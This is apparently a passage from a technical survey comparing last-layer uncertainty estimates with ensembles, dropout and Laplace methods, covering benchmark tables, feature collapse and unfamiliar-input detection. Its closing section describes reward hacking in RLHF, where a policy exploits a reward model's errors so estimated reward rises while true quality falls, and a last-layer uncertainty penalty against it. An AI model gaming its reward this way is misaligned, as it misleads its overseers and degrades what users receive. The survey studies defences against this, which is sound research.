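Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues also trained networks on red wines and used the variance to detect white wines. The AUROC rose from 0.88 to 0.96. On a CIFAR-10 image classifier, it rose from 0.88 to 0.91 for house numbers and from 0.62 to 0.65 for CIFAR-100 images, which are harder to distinguish. The gains on images were only slightly larger than their standard errors. The expected calibration error fell from 0.046 to 0.029, each with a standard error of 0.01.

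### How much of the gain is scale

These comparisons do not show how much of the improvement comes from the earlier layers' gradients and how much from a wider prior. The regression set-up describes how to fit the noise variance but not the prior variance of the final weights. The ordinary last layer's prior may therefore have been too narrow, in which case almost any method that widened it would have improved the scores.

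Bigi and colleagues' results suggest that this explains much of the regression gain. On Concrete and Energy, their ordinary last-layer variance did as well as the projection. The comparison is rough, because the networks and data splits differ and a more accurate network gets a better NLL. A direct test would use Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' networks and fit both constants for the ordinary last layer.

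Under the wide-network argument, the projection should also have a large effect on scale. If the gradient kernel is L + 1 times the feature kernel, then I + PᵀP is close to (L + 1)I. For the regression networks, which have two hidden layers, the projection would only divide the ridge term by 3, so it would not help anyone who already chooses that term on validation data.

Exploration is particularly sensitive to scale, because too narrow a prior directly reduces the program's range of possible rewards. The bandit program adjusted the noise variance based on recent errors, but Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues describe no similar adjustment of the prior.

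The wine result is harder to explain this way. The AUROC does not depend on α², so refitting α² could not have raised it from 0.88 to 0.96. A smaller ridge term could have contributed, because it can change the ranking. The rest of the gain would have to come from the projection treating some directions differently from others.

Most of the difference between the last layer and the full network disappears in Wilson and colleagues' experiments once each method has its own scale. In regression, they fit the scales on validation data. In two illustrations with artificial data, they chose the scales by eye, and the last layer needed about five times the full network's prior variance in one and seven times in the other. These larger prior variances are consistent with Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' claim that the raw last-layer variance is too small.

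Wilson and colleagues mention the projection as an "ad-hoc" set of features but do not test it, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues leave full-network linearisation out of their benchmark tables. No study therefore compares all three methods on the same trained networks with equally careful tuning.

### Inputs with equal features

The projection computes everything from f, so two inputs with the same features still get the same variance. Full-network linearisation can give them different variances. Suppose each building is described by two numbers, (1, 0) for a brick house and (0, 1) for a glass tower. The body has one ReLU unit that adds the two numbers, each with weight 1, and the final weight is also 1. Both buildings then have the single feature 1. The gradient with respect to the earlier layer's weights is (1, 0) for the house and (0, 1) for the tower, because each building's nonzero number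 is multiplied by a different weight.

If the training set contains 100 houses and no towers, and the noise and prior variances are 1, the three methods give these variances.

| Method | House | Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Last layer with projection | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Full network | 0.0100 | 1.50 |

In this example, the projection is exact on the training data but fails for the tower, because its relation between f and b was fitted only to houses. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' error bound includes a separate term for this kind of mismatch on new inputs, but a network's owner cannot measure that term in advance for inputs of an unknown kind.

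A milder version of the problem affects directions that the training features barely use, where the data determine P poorly. For their image classifiers, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues added a ridge penalty when fitting P. Along a direction that no training input uses, the penalty sets the correction to zero and leaves the ordinary last-layer prior, so the method adds nothing where an unfamiliar input would stand out most clearly.

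In the example, full-network linearisation has an advantage over both last-layer methods. The same effect could also explain the full network's small lead on unfamiliar images, if the earlier layers of those classifiers mapped some of these images to familiar features. Wilson and colleagues did not check for this, but their results suggest that the effect was usually small on their datasets.

According to Wilson and colleagues, Watson et al. argued in 2021 that last-layer features can overfit, which limits the quality of the uncertainty estimates. This is especially a concern when the earlier layers are trained to maximise the marginal likelihood of a Bayesian last layer, and Watson et al. proposed adding a term to that objective. Widening the prior on the final weights does not solve this problem. If the earlier layers have discarded information needed for new inputs, the projection has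 no access to it either.

### One solution or several

Uncertainty estimates from the last layer and from full-network linearisation could agree perfectly and still differ from an ensemble's. Both use the features and gradients of one trained network, so they describe the effect of small changes to its weights. An ensemble also includes the variance between networks whose earlier layers were trained separately.

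The house and tower network shows the difference. Every training building has zero as its second input, so without weight decay, training leaves the weight on that input at its random initial value. Suppose three networks have weights of 1, −0.5 and 2 on the second input, and all of them fit the houses perfectly with their other weights equal to 1. For the tower, they predict 1, 0 and 2. The second network predicts 0 because its negative weight makes the ReLU unit output zero.

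In the second network, the unit is switched off, so the tower's feature is zero and a small change in any weight leaves the prediction at zero. The prediction's gradient is therefore zero, and so are the last-layer and full-network variances. The ensemble's variance is 0.67. Someone who had trained only this network would find that the two linearised methods agreed, even though both underestimate the uncertainty.

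Larger networks rarely fail so completely, but Fort and colleagues' image experiments, described earlier, support the same conclusion. In their survey, Gillis and Trappenberg also classify methods separately by how much of the network varies and by how the method produces its predictions. They find the strongest uncertainty estimates only among methods that train multiple complete networks, which excludes full-network linearisation even though it covers every weight.

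The experiments by Wilson and colleagues support the conclusion that, near a single trained solution and with the scale fitted, adding the earlier layers' weights usually changes little. They interpret this result more broadly, as a sign that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features rather than from the features themselves. In their image tests, the deep ensemble was the strongest method overall.

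## Head-to-head tests of the estimates

An ensemble covers more sources of error than the last-layer variance, but it is not necessarily better at identifying large errors. The few direct comparisons on data of the same kind as the training data disagree. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the networks' accuracy, in how each method handles noise, and in which version of the last-layer method the researchers used.

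### Nine regression datasets

In 2024, Bigi and colleagues compared their last-layer variance, computed from the full matrix, with deep ensembles and MC dropout on nine datasets from a standard benchmark. The first three columns of the table give each method's test scores, where lower is better. The last three give each method's gain over a constant variance equal to its own mean squared error, extending the earlier calculation for Energy to the other datasets.

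| Dataset | NLL, last layer | NLL, ensemble | NLL, dropout | Gain, last layer | Gain, ensemble | Gain, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 3.09 | 3.06 | 3.04 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Energy | 0.69 | 1.38 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.78 | −0.06 |
| Kin8nm | −1.12 | −1.20 | −0.95 | – | – | – |
| Naval | −7.07 | −5.63 | −3.80 | – | – | – |
| Power | 2.83 | 2.79 | 2.80 | −0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Protein | 2.91 | 2.83 | 2.89 | −0.06 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
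| Wine | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.93 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Yacht | 1.58 | 1.18 | 1.55 | 0.01 | 0.70 | −0.03 |
| Year | 3.61 | 3.35 | 3.59 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

(The published errors for Kin8nm and Naval have too few digits for this calculation.)

In the first three columns, the methods are close on most datasets, though the last layer wins easily on Energy and Naval and loses to the ensemble on Yacht and Year. Judging by the gains, which are again rough, only the ensemble did noticeably better than a constant on any of the seven datasets. It was also the only method with a noise output that can vary between inputs. Dropout changes the body of the network too but gained almost nothing, so the noise output probably accounts for much of the ensemble's advantage.

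The Year dataset gives the cleanest comparison because the two errors are nearly equal, at 8.91 for the last-layer network and 8.89 for the ensemble. The difference in NLL therefore comes from the variances. On Yacht, the last-layer network had a lower error than the ensemble (1.19 against 1.58) but a worse NLL. The gap in NLL is only about twice its standard error.

The last layer's large win on Energy came from a more accurate network (an error of 0.49 against the ensemble's 2.09). Dividing all of the ensemble's errors and standard deviations by 4.27 would give it the same accuracy and lower its NLL by ln 4.27, or 1.45. Its NLL would then be −0.07, much better than the last layer's 0.69.

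Bigi and colleagues appear to have copied the rival scores from older papers, though their appendix says that they also trained their own ensembles and found no significant differences from "the literature results". Their networks trained on 80% of each dataset, with 10% held back for validation, while earlier researchers had trained on 90%. Bigi and colleagues followed the training protocol of the MC dropout paper, but the published ensembles used a different one. A newer ensemble, trained by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues in 2026, scored 0.94 on Energy, which closes more than half of the gap.

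### Finding a classifier's mistakes

Wilson and colleagues ran all the methods themselves, comparing the last-layer sampler described earlier with ensembles, dropout and a Kronecker-factored last-layer Laplace approximation. The table gives each method's AUROC for separating wrong predictions from right ones using the variance of the predicted class's probability.

| Network and dataset | Last-layer sampler | Ensemble | Dropout | Last-layer Laplace |
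|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.852 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-9, Fashion-MNIST | 0.919 | 0.925 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.922 | 0.920 | 0.907 | 0.911 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.826 | 0.783 | 0.811 | 0.704 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.915 | 0.847 | 0.908 | 0.915 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.811 | – | 0.500 | – |

The last-layer sampler matched or beat dropout on every dataset and beat the ensemble on four of the five datasets where both ran. Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. The CIFAR-10 network makes about 750 mistakes on the test set, so sampling error alone is around 0.007, more than three times the gap between the last layer and the ensemble. The gaps on CIFAR-100 and SVHN are much larger, but they also come from one reported score per method.

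MC dropout's AUROC of exactly 0.500 on ImageNet may be due to a fault in the set-up. If no dropout layer was active, the variance would be zero for every image, which would produce this score.

The comparison with the ensemble also has the problem mentioned earlier, that each method is scored on its own mistakes. Suppose one network classifies 100 images and gets 10 wrong. Six of the mistakes have a high variance, and the other four have the same low variance as the 90 correct predictions. With ties counting as half, the AUROC is 0.80. An ensemble might classify the six high-variance images correctly by averaging, while its members' predictions for them still vary. It then makes four mistakes, all with low variance, and its AUROC is 0.47. The ensemble is the better classifier, but its AUROC is lower because it has corrected the mistakes that were easy to detect.

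### The same predictions for every method

The likelihood score that Wilson and colleagues use avoids this problem because it gives every method the same mean prediction. The table gives the negative of their log-likelihood, so lower is better.

| Network and dataset | Last-layer sampler | Ensemble | Dropout | Last-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, Fashion-MNIST | 0.215 | 0.226 | 0.268 | 0.273 |
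| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.243 | 0.239 | 0.266 | 0.272 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1.046 | 1.115 | 1.049 | 1.070 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.432 | 0.453 | 0.490 | 0.492 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.963 | – | 0.965 | – |

The last-layer sampler scores best on four of the five datasets, and the ensemble on the fifth, CIFAR-10. These scores are good evidence that, on familiar images, the last-layer variance can be as informative about a single network's errors as an ensemble's disagreement.

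These tests do not show that the last-layer sampler can replace an ensemble, because they fix the predictions and so remove the ensemble's gain in accuracy. In experiments by Jordahn and colleagues, going from one network to ten lowered the NLL on CIFAR-100 by 0.25, more than three times the 0.07 by which the last-layer sampler beat the ensemble in the table.

The scale of the variances could also have affected the ranking. Wilson and colleagues justify fitting a scale for the linearised methods on the grounds that it is equivalent to changing the prior. It is unclear whether the ensemble and dropout got the same tuning. If they didn't, part of the last layer's lead comes from better calibration.

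### Two last-layer methods on one network

On CIFAR-100, the AUROC for finding mistakes was 0.826 for the sampler, 0.783 for an ensemble and 0.704 for the Laplace approximation. The sampler and the Laplace approximation used the same trained network and both treat only the final layer as uncertain, so the Laplace score alone is not enough to conclude that last-layer estimates are much worse than an ensemble's.

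Most of this gap disappears when the measure of uncertainty is mutual information instead of the variance of one probability. The sampler then scores 0.856, the ensemble 0.843, the Laplace approximation 0.842 and dropout 0.825. This may be because a probability with mean p can't have a variance above p(1 − p). With 100 classes, the network may give its top class a probability of only 0.1 on a very doubtful image, which limits the variance to 0.09. An image with a top probability of 0.5 can have a variance of up to 0.25. If the weight distribution is wide, the more doubtful image can therefore have the lower variance. Mutual information adds up the contributions of all the classes, so this limit affects it less.

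The two methods also differ in at least three ways, so Kronecker factoring may not be to blame for the rest of the gap:

- The sampler fits the original network's logits by squared error, which gives every training example equal weight. The Laplace approximation gives almost no weight to examples that the network classifies confidently.
- The Laplace approximation uses the Kronecker-factored shortcut.
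- Wilson and colleagues chose the Laplace prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, while the sampler had a preset prior width for each dataset.

A test that changed one of these at a time would be more informative about the cause.

### Deciding which molecules to trust

Chemists identify unknown molecules by breaking them into fragments and measuring the fragments' masses, which gives a mass spectrum. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied a network that uses this spectrum to predict a fingerprint, a list of 4,096 probabilities that the molecule contains particular substructures. A program then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match the fingerprint. The top-ranked candidate is correct only about 12% of the time, so it is useful to know which results to discard.

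The test set has 17,556 spectra from molecules that are structurally different from the training molecules, so it is somewhat harder than a random split. Jürgens and colleagues sorted the spectra by uncertainty and measured how fast the error rate fell as they discarded the most uncertain ones. Their score is 0 if every wrong result is discarded first and 1 if the order is random. They compared an ensemble of five networks, dropout with 50 passes and a diagonal last-layer Laplace approximation with 50 draws. In the table, a result counts as right if the true molecule is among the first 1, 5 or 20 candidates.

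| Uncertainty | First 1 | First 5 | First 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.359 |
| Dropout, total uncertainty | 0.369 | 0.358 | 0.388 |
| Last-layer Laplace, total uncertainty | 0.392 | 0.442 | 0.500 |
| Number of candidates, same predictions as Laplace | 0.531 | 0.432 | 0.373 |

The last-layer method came third in every column. For the first 5 and the first 20, discarding the spectra with the most candidates would have worked better, and it doesn't require the network.

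Total uncertainty here is the average entropy of the candidate probabilities within each draw plus the disagreement between draws. For the first 20 candidates, the average entropy alone scores 0.407 for both the ensemble and dropout, and 0.508 for the last layer. Adding the disagreement improves the score by 0.048 for the ensemble, 0.019 for dropout and only 0.008 for the last layer. However, most of the last layer's deficit is already present in its score from average entropy alone.

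The choice of score matters here too. Jürgens and colleagues also measured how much the ranks of the first 20 candidates change from one draw to the next. The three methods almost tie on this measure, with scores of 0.324, 0.327 and 0.345.

### What a diagonal matrix can do to the ranking

Jürgens and colleagues fitted the Laplace approximation on 200 batches, or 12,800 of about 194,000 training spectra, and kept only the diagonal of the matrix. This shortcut changes the size of the variances and can also reverse their order.

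Suppose again that 100 training buildings all have features (2, 1) and the ridge term is 1. Building A has features (6, 3), which are in the same proportion as those of the training buildings. Building B has features (1, −2), a combination the training data never contained.

| Matrix | Raw variance, A | Raw variance, B |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.09 | 5.0 |
| Diagonal | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The full matrix gives B over 50 times the variance of A. The diagonal gives A the higher variance because its features are larger.

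The full matrix might not have helped with the mass spectra, however. Jürgens and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector is from the average training vector, allowing for the correlations between features. If a final layer has a constant term and the ridge term is negligible, the raw last-layer variance of a regression network equals

(1 + D²)/N,

where D is the Mahalanobis distance and N is the number of training examples. Both quantities then rank inputs in exactly the same order. On the mass spectra, this distance scored 0.977, 0.928 and 0.893, close to random. (They first scaled each feature vector to length 1, which removes some information.)

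The features alone are poor predictors of whether the network will choose the right molecule, because that depends on the other candidates. The network may predict a fingerprint accurately and still choose the wrong molecule if several candidates have nearly the same fingerprint. For the same reason, uncertainty about the fingerprint itself scored about 0.9 or worse with all three methods, including the ensemble.

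### Pretrained classifiers and language models

Chun, Park and colleagues (2026) proposed another post hoc method in *Evidential Transformation Network* and tested it against the usual ones. A small added network reads the last-layer features and predicts how much to scale the logits for each input. The scaled logits set the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over class probabilities. The added network learns from a small labelled dataset, so unlike the last-layer variance, it can learn directly which features are associated with mistakes.

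On CIFAR-10, Chun and colleagues compared a Kronecker-factored last-layer Laplace approximation, an ensemble of three networks and dropout with 20 passes. For each method, they ranked test images by the highest class probability and computed the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), which is high if the correct predictions come first. A random order gives an AUPR equal to the method's accuracy, so more accurate methods start from a higher baseline. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving the share of the difference in AUPR between a random and a perfect order that each method achieves.

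| Method | Accuracy | AUPR | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, fine-tuned | 87.95% | 97.66% | 81% |
| Dropout | 87.12% | 95.68% | 66% |
| Last-layer Laplace | 89.05% | 98.66% | 88% |
| Ensemble | 90.69% | 98.93% | 89% |
| Evidential Transformation Network | 90.70% | 98.99% | 89% |

The last-layer method performed about as well as the ensemble and much better than dropout. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 scores of Wilson and colleagues, though here the variance affects the ranking only indirectly, through the averaged probabilities.

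The ImageNet results can't support a comparison. The reported AUPR for the diagonal Laplace approximation is 0.13%, with an accuracy of 69.81%. But at that accuracy, even the worst possible order, with every wrong prediction ahead of every right one, would give an AUPR of about 48%. Comparing the predictions with unrelated labels in a 1,000-class problem would give a score near 0.1%, so a software error seems likely. The ensemble is also unrepresentative. Its accuracy was only 27%, against 79.6% for the method that leaves the pretrained network unchanged, apparently because fine-tuning on a fifth of the validation images damaged its members.

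Chun and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to answer multiple-choice questions. Dropout scored an AUPR of 96.94% on one set of questions and 97.18% on the other, compared with 96.66% and 94.51% for the ensemble. The Laplace approximation scored 64.98% and 51.27%, again lower than its accuracy allows. It covered the small sets of weights added throughout the model for fine-tuning, not the last layer, so these results are not evidence about last-layer variance.

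### Robot movements

The robot policies that Römer and colleagues studied build a movement from random noise. At each of several steps, the network outputs a velocity, which specifies how to change the current draft of the movement. To measure uncertainty, they run one network through the steps and compare its velocity v₁ with the velocity v₂ that a second network would have chosen at the same point. The score is the average over the steps of

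[s/(1 − s)] |v₁ − v₂|²,

where s runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. They prove that, for ideal velocities and infinitely small steps, this equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' distributions of movements. The weights rise steeply. With ten steps, the last one has a weight of 9 out of a total of 19.3, so nearly half of the weight falls on the final adjustment.

The second network can be trained separately or drawn from a diagonal Laplace approximation of the last layer. Two separately trained networks did better in tests by Römer and colleagues, who also report that their method detected failures with an overall accuracy 8 percentage points higher than existing methods.

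This comparison puts the last-layer approach at a disadvantage because the approximation is diagonal and a single draw is a noisy substitute for the closed formula. For one output, the squared difference between the trained layer and a random draw has the right average, but its standard deviation is 1.4 times that average. Averaging over the many outputs that make up a movement reduces this noise. However, the second network described earlier, made by adding plain random noise to the first one's weights, came close to the ensemble that needed the least compute. A carefully derived covariance may therefore matter less for this task than changing more of the network.

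### What decides the winner

The comparisons disagree most on CIFAR-100. The table gives the NLL from three studies. The networks differ between studies, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Study | Last-layer method | Predictions | Last layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues | Sampler | Same network for both | 1.046 | 1.115 |
| Wilson and colleagues | Laplace, Kronecker | Same network for both | 1.070 | 1.115 |
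| Jordahn and colleagues | Laplace | Each method's own | 0.997 | 0.770 |
| Harrison and colleagues | Laplace | Each method's own | 1.048 | 0.674 |

The last-layer method does better than the ensemble when both have to use the same predictions, even with the Kronecker shortcut, but much worse when the ensemble can use its own. The first two rows apply to someone who has to keep an existing network's predictions, and the other two to someone who can train and run several networks.

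In regression, modeling the noise seems to matter more than varying the body. The ensemble beat a constant variance because it could learn how the noise varied across inputs, but a last-layer method can include a noise model too. None of these studies compares a full-matrix last-layer variance plus a noise model with an ensemble of networks trained the same way.

The choice of last-layer method has a less predictable effect. Outside image classification, last-layer methods clearly lost only two tests, on mass spectra and robot movements, and both used diagonal approximations. But in the mass-spectrum test, a score based on the full matrix did even worse, because the features contained too little information about which results would be wrong. A better approximation can restore the ranking that the features support, but it can't account for errors that depend on something other than the features.

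## Inputs unlike the training data

The last-layer variance depends on an input only through its features. Training shapes these features to give good predictions on the training data, but it does not directly control the features of inputs unlike that data. If the network gives such an input features similar to those of training inputs, the variance is low even if the prediction is wrong.

Suppose the 100 common inputs in the two-feature example, with features (1, 0), are brick houses, and the network then receives a glass tower. The tower's variance is 0.5 if the body maps it to (0, 1), but only 0.0099, the same as a house's, if the body maps it to (1, 0). Mapping the tower close to the houses also lowers its variance sharply, because the formula squares the features. With features (1, 0.1), the second feature adds only 0.005 to the tower's variance, a hundredth of what it would add if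 its value were 1.

### Feature collapse and neural collapse

Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate feature collapse with a network trained only on dogs and cats, which gives a mouse almost the same features as a cat and confidently labels it a cat. A body without feature collapse satisfies

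L₁ d(x, x′) ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L₂ d(x, x′),

where h(x) is the feature vector of input x, d is a meaningful distance between inputs, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart. The upper bound keeps similar inputs together, which helps the network generalise.

Neural collapse is a related change in the features of the training inputs. It occurs in classifiers late in training, when the training error has stopped falling but the loss has not. It has four signs:

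- The features of all training inputs in a class converge to the class mean.
- The class means become equally long, measured from their common centre, and spread as far apart as possible.
- Each class's final-layer weights line up with its mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

Training for accuracy encourages both kinds of collapse. A classifier's loss depends only on its logits and the correct label. Two breeds of dog have the same label, so keeping their features apart doesn't lower the loss. Even after the network classifies every training image correctly, it can lower the loss further by moving the features of the images it classifies least confidently towards those of the images it classifies most confidently. A body trained to discard most differences between cats may also discard the differences between a cat and a mouse.

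Ansuini and colleagues (2019), cited by Wilson and colleagues, measured this compression in trained image networks. The final features varied in far fewer dimensions than the layer has, often ten or more times fewer, and the networks whose features varied in the fewest dimensions tended to be the most accurate. The pattern disappeared in networks trained on noisy labels.

The variance can still reveal unfamiliar inputs after neural collapse. If the training features occupy only a few directions, an input with a component in any other direction gets a noticeably higher variance. But the variance can be too low between the classes. Suppose 100 training inputs have features (1, 0), another 100 have (0, 1), and ς² = 1. The raw variance is 0.0099 at either point but only 0.0050 at (0.5, 0.5), where there are no training inputs. A classifier would probably give the two classes similar probabilities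 there, so its low confidence would be a better warning than the variance.

### Far from the data in a ReLU network

Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that when almost any input is scaled up to extreme distances by a growing factor δ, the confidence of an ordinary ReLU classifier tends to 1. This happens because a ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each one. The scaled input eventually stays in one region, where the logits grow linearly with δ.

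With two classes, a Gaussian over the last layer prevents this, because the logit's standard deviation grows as fast as the logit itself. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence in the limit is at most

logistic( |w₀| / √(πλ/8) ),

where w₀ is the vector of trained final weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

In the earlier classifier example with a ridge term of 0.01, the first weight is 4.6 with a variance of 1, and the second weight is zero. The corrected confidence rises as the input moves away from the data, from 0.98 at (1, 0) to 0.9993 at (10, 0), which is well outside the training range, and approaches 0.9994 farther out.

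The theorem also doesn't prevent overconfidence close to the training data. An unfamiliar photograph has pixel values in the same range as a familiar one, so the limit of large δ never applies to it. If the body maps it to familiar features, the confidence can be as high as for a familiar photograph.

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the theorem by multiplying images of random noise by 100 and giving them to two-class networks trained on four datasets. Average confidence was 98.8% or higher for the ordinary networks and between 50.6% and 67.5% with the last-layer Gaussian. With temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one fitted constant, average confidence was still 95.9% or higher. The Gaussian also lowered average confidence on familiar images. For the network trained to tell two handwritten digits apart, it fell from 99.9% to 79.4%, which is probably too low for such an easy task.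 They had chosen the prior variance to give high confidence on validation images and low confidence on random noise, so the method was partly tuned for this test.

With more than two classes, there is no theorem, and the results varied. For noise multiplied by 2,000, the last-layer Gaussian lowered a CIFAR-10 network's average confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. On a network for handwritten digits, confidence stayed at 99.9% with the last-layer Gaussian but fell to 55.6% with a Kronecker-factored Gaussian over all the layers. On ordinary unfamiliar images, the last-layer Gaussian helped only slightly. It raised the AUROC from 0.958 to 0.964 for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, and from 0.892 to 0.920 for telling letters from digits. The all-layer Gaussian did worse than the last-layer one on both, at 0.948 and 0.896.

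The theorem also requires features that can grow without limit. With a bounded activation function such as tanh, every feature stays between −1 and 1, so the raw variance in the two-feature example cannot exceed 1/101 + 1/2 = 0.51. With D such features, the bound is D/ς². As the input grows, the first layer's units approach their limits, after which the prediction and the variance change little, although the true outcome might still change. Many language models rescale the feature vector to a roughly fixed length before the final layer, which also bounds the variance.

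### Tests on unfamiliar inputs

Bigi and colleagues split a dataset of California house prices by distance from the ocean, then trained the network and fitted the scale factor using only the homes far from the ocean. The predicted variance was clearly higher for the homes near the ocean, and it matched the mean squared error well in both groups. This is a good result, since the scale factor was fitted without coastal data. However, each input is a short list of numbers, so feature collapse may be less of a danger than with images. The test also did not compare the method with an ensemble or dropout.

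Wilson and colleagues compared the methods on images. The table gives the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones, with mutual information as the uncertainty measure.

| Network and training data | Last-layer sampler | Last-layer Laplace | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, MNIST | 0.985 | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.977 |
| ResNet-9, Fashion-MNIST | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.974 |
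| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.900 | 0.894 | 0.919 | 0.884 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.891 | 0.833 |
| ResNet-50, SVHN | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.957 | 0.907 |

The ensemble did best on all five datasets, with the largest gap on SVHN. Even the small gap on Fashion-MNIST means that the last-layer sampler ranked 2.5% of the pairs wrongly, compared with 0.2% for the ensemble. When Wilson and colleagues used the variance of the predicted class's probability instead, the last-layer sampler scored higher than the ensemble on CIFAR-100 (0.838 to 0.797) and lower on the other four datasets.

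These results fit the feature-collapse explanation. An ensemble's members have separately trained bodies, so they are less likely to all map an unfamiliar image to familiar features. The two last-layer methods share one body and scored almost the same, even though they compute variance differently.

Gillis, Spadon and colleagues tested a method closely related to the last-layer variance. It finds the 32 perpendicular directions along which the training features vary least, then scores an input by the length of its component in those directions. This amounts to adding up cₖ² over those directions and ignoring the rest.

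Two networks were trained on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.223 with the weaker network (82% accuracy) and 0.792 with the stronger one (94% accuracy). With the weaker network, house numbers therefore usually scored as more typical than the familiar images. For images from the other five CIFAR-10 classes, the score was near chance on both networks. Ignoring the vector's length and using only its direction raised the AUROC for these images by 0.16 to 0.18, and house numbers no longer usually scored as more typical than the familiar images. The last-layer variance also grows with the square of the features' length, so it may be too low for unfamiliar images that activate the features only weakly.

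### Training the body to keep inputs apart

One way to prevent feature collapse is to constrain the body during training. Spectral normalisation rescales each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which limits how much a layer can stretch the differences between inputs. To stop the layer from shrinking those differences to nothing, the method also needs residual layers, which add their input to their output: h(x) = x + g(x). If g changes by at most c times the change in its input, with c below 1, then

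(1 − c) |x − x′| ≤ |h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ (1 + c) |x − x′|.

A layer that does not add its input back has no such lower bound, because its smallest singular values can be zero whatever the largest one is. The guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5 and ten layers, the lower bound is 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth of the original distance. The guarantee also applies to distances between raw inputs, such as differences in pixel values, which may have little to do with what the images show.

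Two methods combine such a body with a last layer that measures distance. SNGP (Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process; Liu et al., 2020) uses a Gaussian process whose covariance depends on the distance between two feature vectors. DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty; Mukhoti et al., 2023) fits a separate Gaussian to the features of each class and treats low density as epistemic uncertainty. DDU would detect the blind-spot input described above. If the features in each class have a standard deviation of 0.1 around their mean, (0.5, 0.5) is seven standard deviations from both means.

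Evidence that the retraining itself helps is mixed. When Wilson and colleagues compared SNGP with ordinary networks on three clusters of points in two dimensions, the last-layer variance of both rose with distance from the clusters. But a network is unlikely to discard information when each input is only two numbers. On CIFAR-10, Jimenez and Katzfuss found that spectral normalisation barely changed a network's calibration error (0.022 compared with 0.023) or its negative log-likelihood (0.153 compared with 0.150). Gillis, Spadon and colleagues likewise conclude that the benefit of disagreement among final layers depends on the quality of the features, not on constraints like spectral normalisation.

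### Reading an earlier layer

Jimenez and Katzfuss avoid retraining by using features from before the collapse. Their probabilistic skip connections work in four steps.

1. At each layer, compute how much of the total variance of the training features lies within classes. A share below 0.2 counts as collapse.
2. Measure how accurately the layer's outputs identify the class when each input goes to the nearest class mean.
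3. Choose the most accurate layer that has not collapsed, and compress its outputs into a shorter feature vector.
4. Fit a Gaussian to each class to detect unfamiliar inputs, and a linear classifier with a Laplace approximation to make predictions.

The networks in this test were trained on handwritten digits, including some that were deliberately ambiguous. The table gives the AUROC for detecting pictures of clothing from feature density and for detecting ambiguous digits from the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

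| Network | Pictures of clothing | Ambiguous digits |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| ResNet-18, spectral normalisation | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| ResNet-18, skip connection | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| VGG-16 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| VGG-16, skip connection | 1.00 | 0.95 |

ResNet-18 already detected the clothing almost perfectly, so it needed no repair. VGG-16 has no residual layers, so the usual spectral normalisation approach can't be applied to it, but using the earlier layer removed nearly all of its errors. Both repairs made ambiguous digits harder to detect.

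On a larger CIFAR-10 network, the skip connection reduced the calibration error on familiar images from 0.023 to 0.005, while accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.8%. The new linear classifier has its own Laplace approximation, which may explain much of the improvement in calibration. The classifier also replaces the network's predictions, although a user could keep the original predictions and use only the density to flag unfamiliar inputs.

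### Optimising against the estimate

In the tests so far, the unfamiliar inputs came from a fixed dataset. The task is harder when an optimiser chooses the inputs, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. Developers first train a reward model on pairs of responses where a person preferred one to the other. They then train the language model, called the policy, to write responses that get a high reward. The policy can learn to exploit the reward model's errors, so the estimated reward rises while the real quality falls. This is called reward overoptimisation or reward hacking.

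Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use the last layer of the reward model to discourage this. For a prompt and response with feature vector e, the uncertainty is

U = b √(eᵀM⁻¹e), where M = λI + Σ eeᵀ.

The sum includes both responses in every training pair. U is the square root of the last-layer variance, with ridge term λ and scale factor b². Assuming an infinitely wide network, Zhang and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the reward's error is at most U plus a constant.

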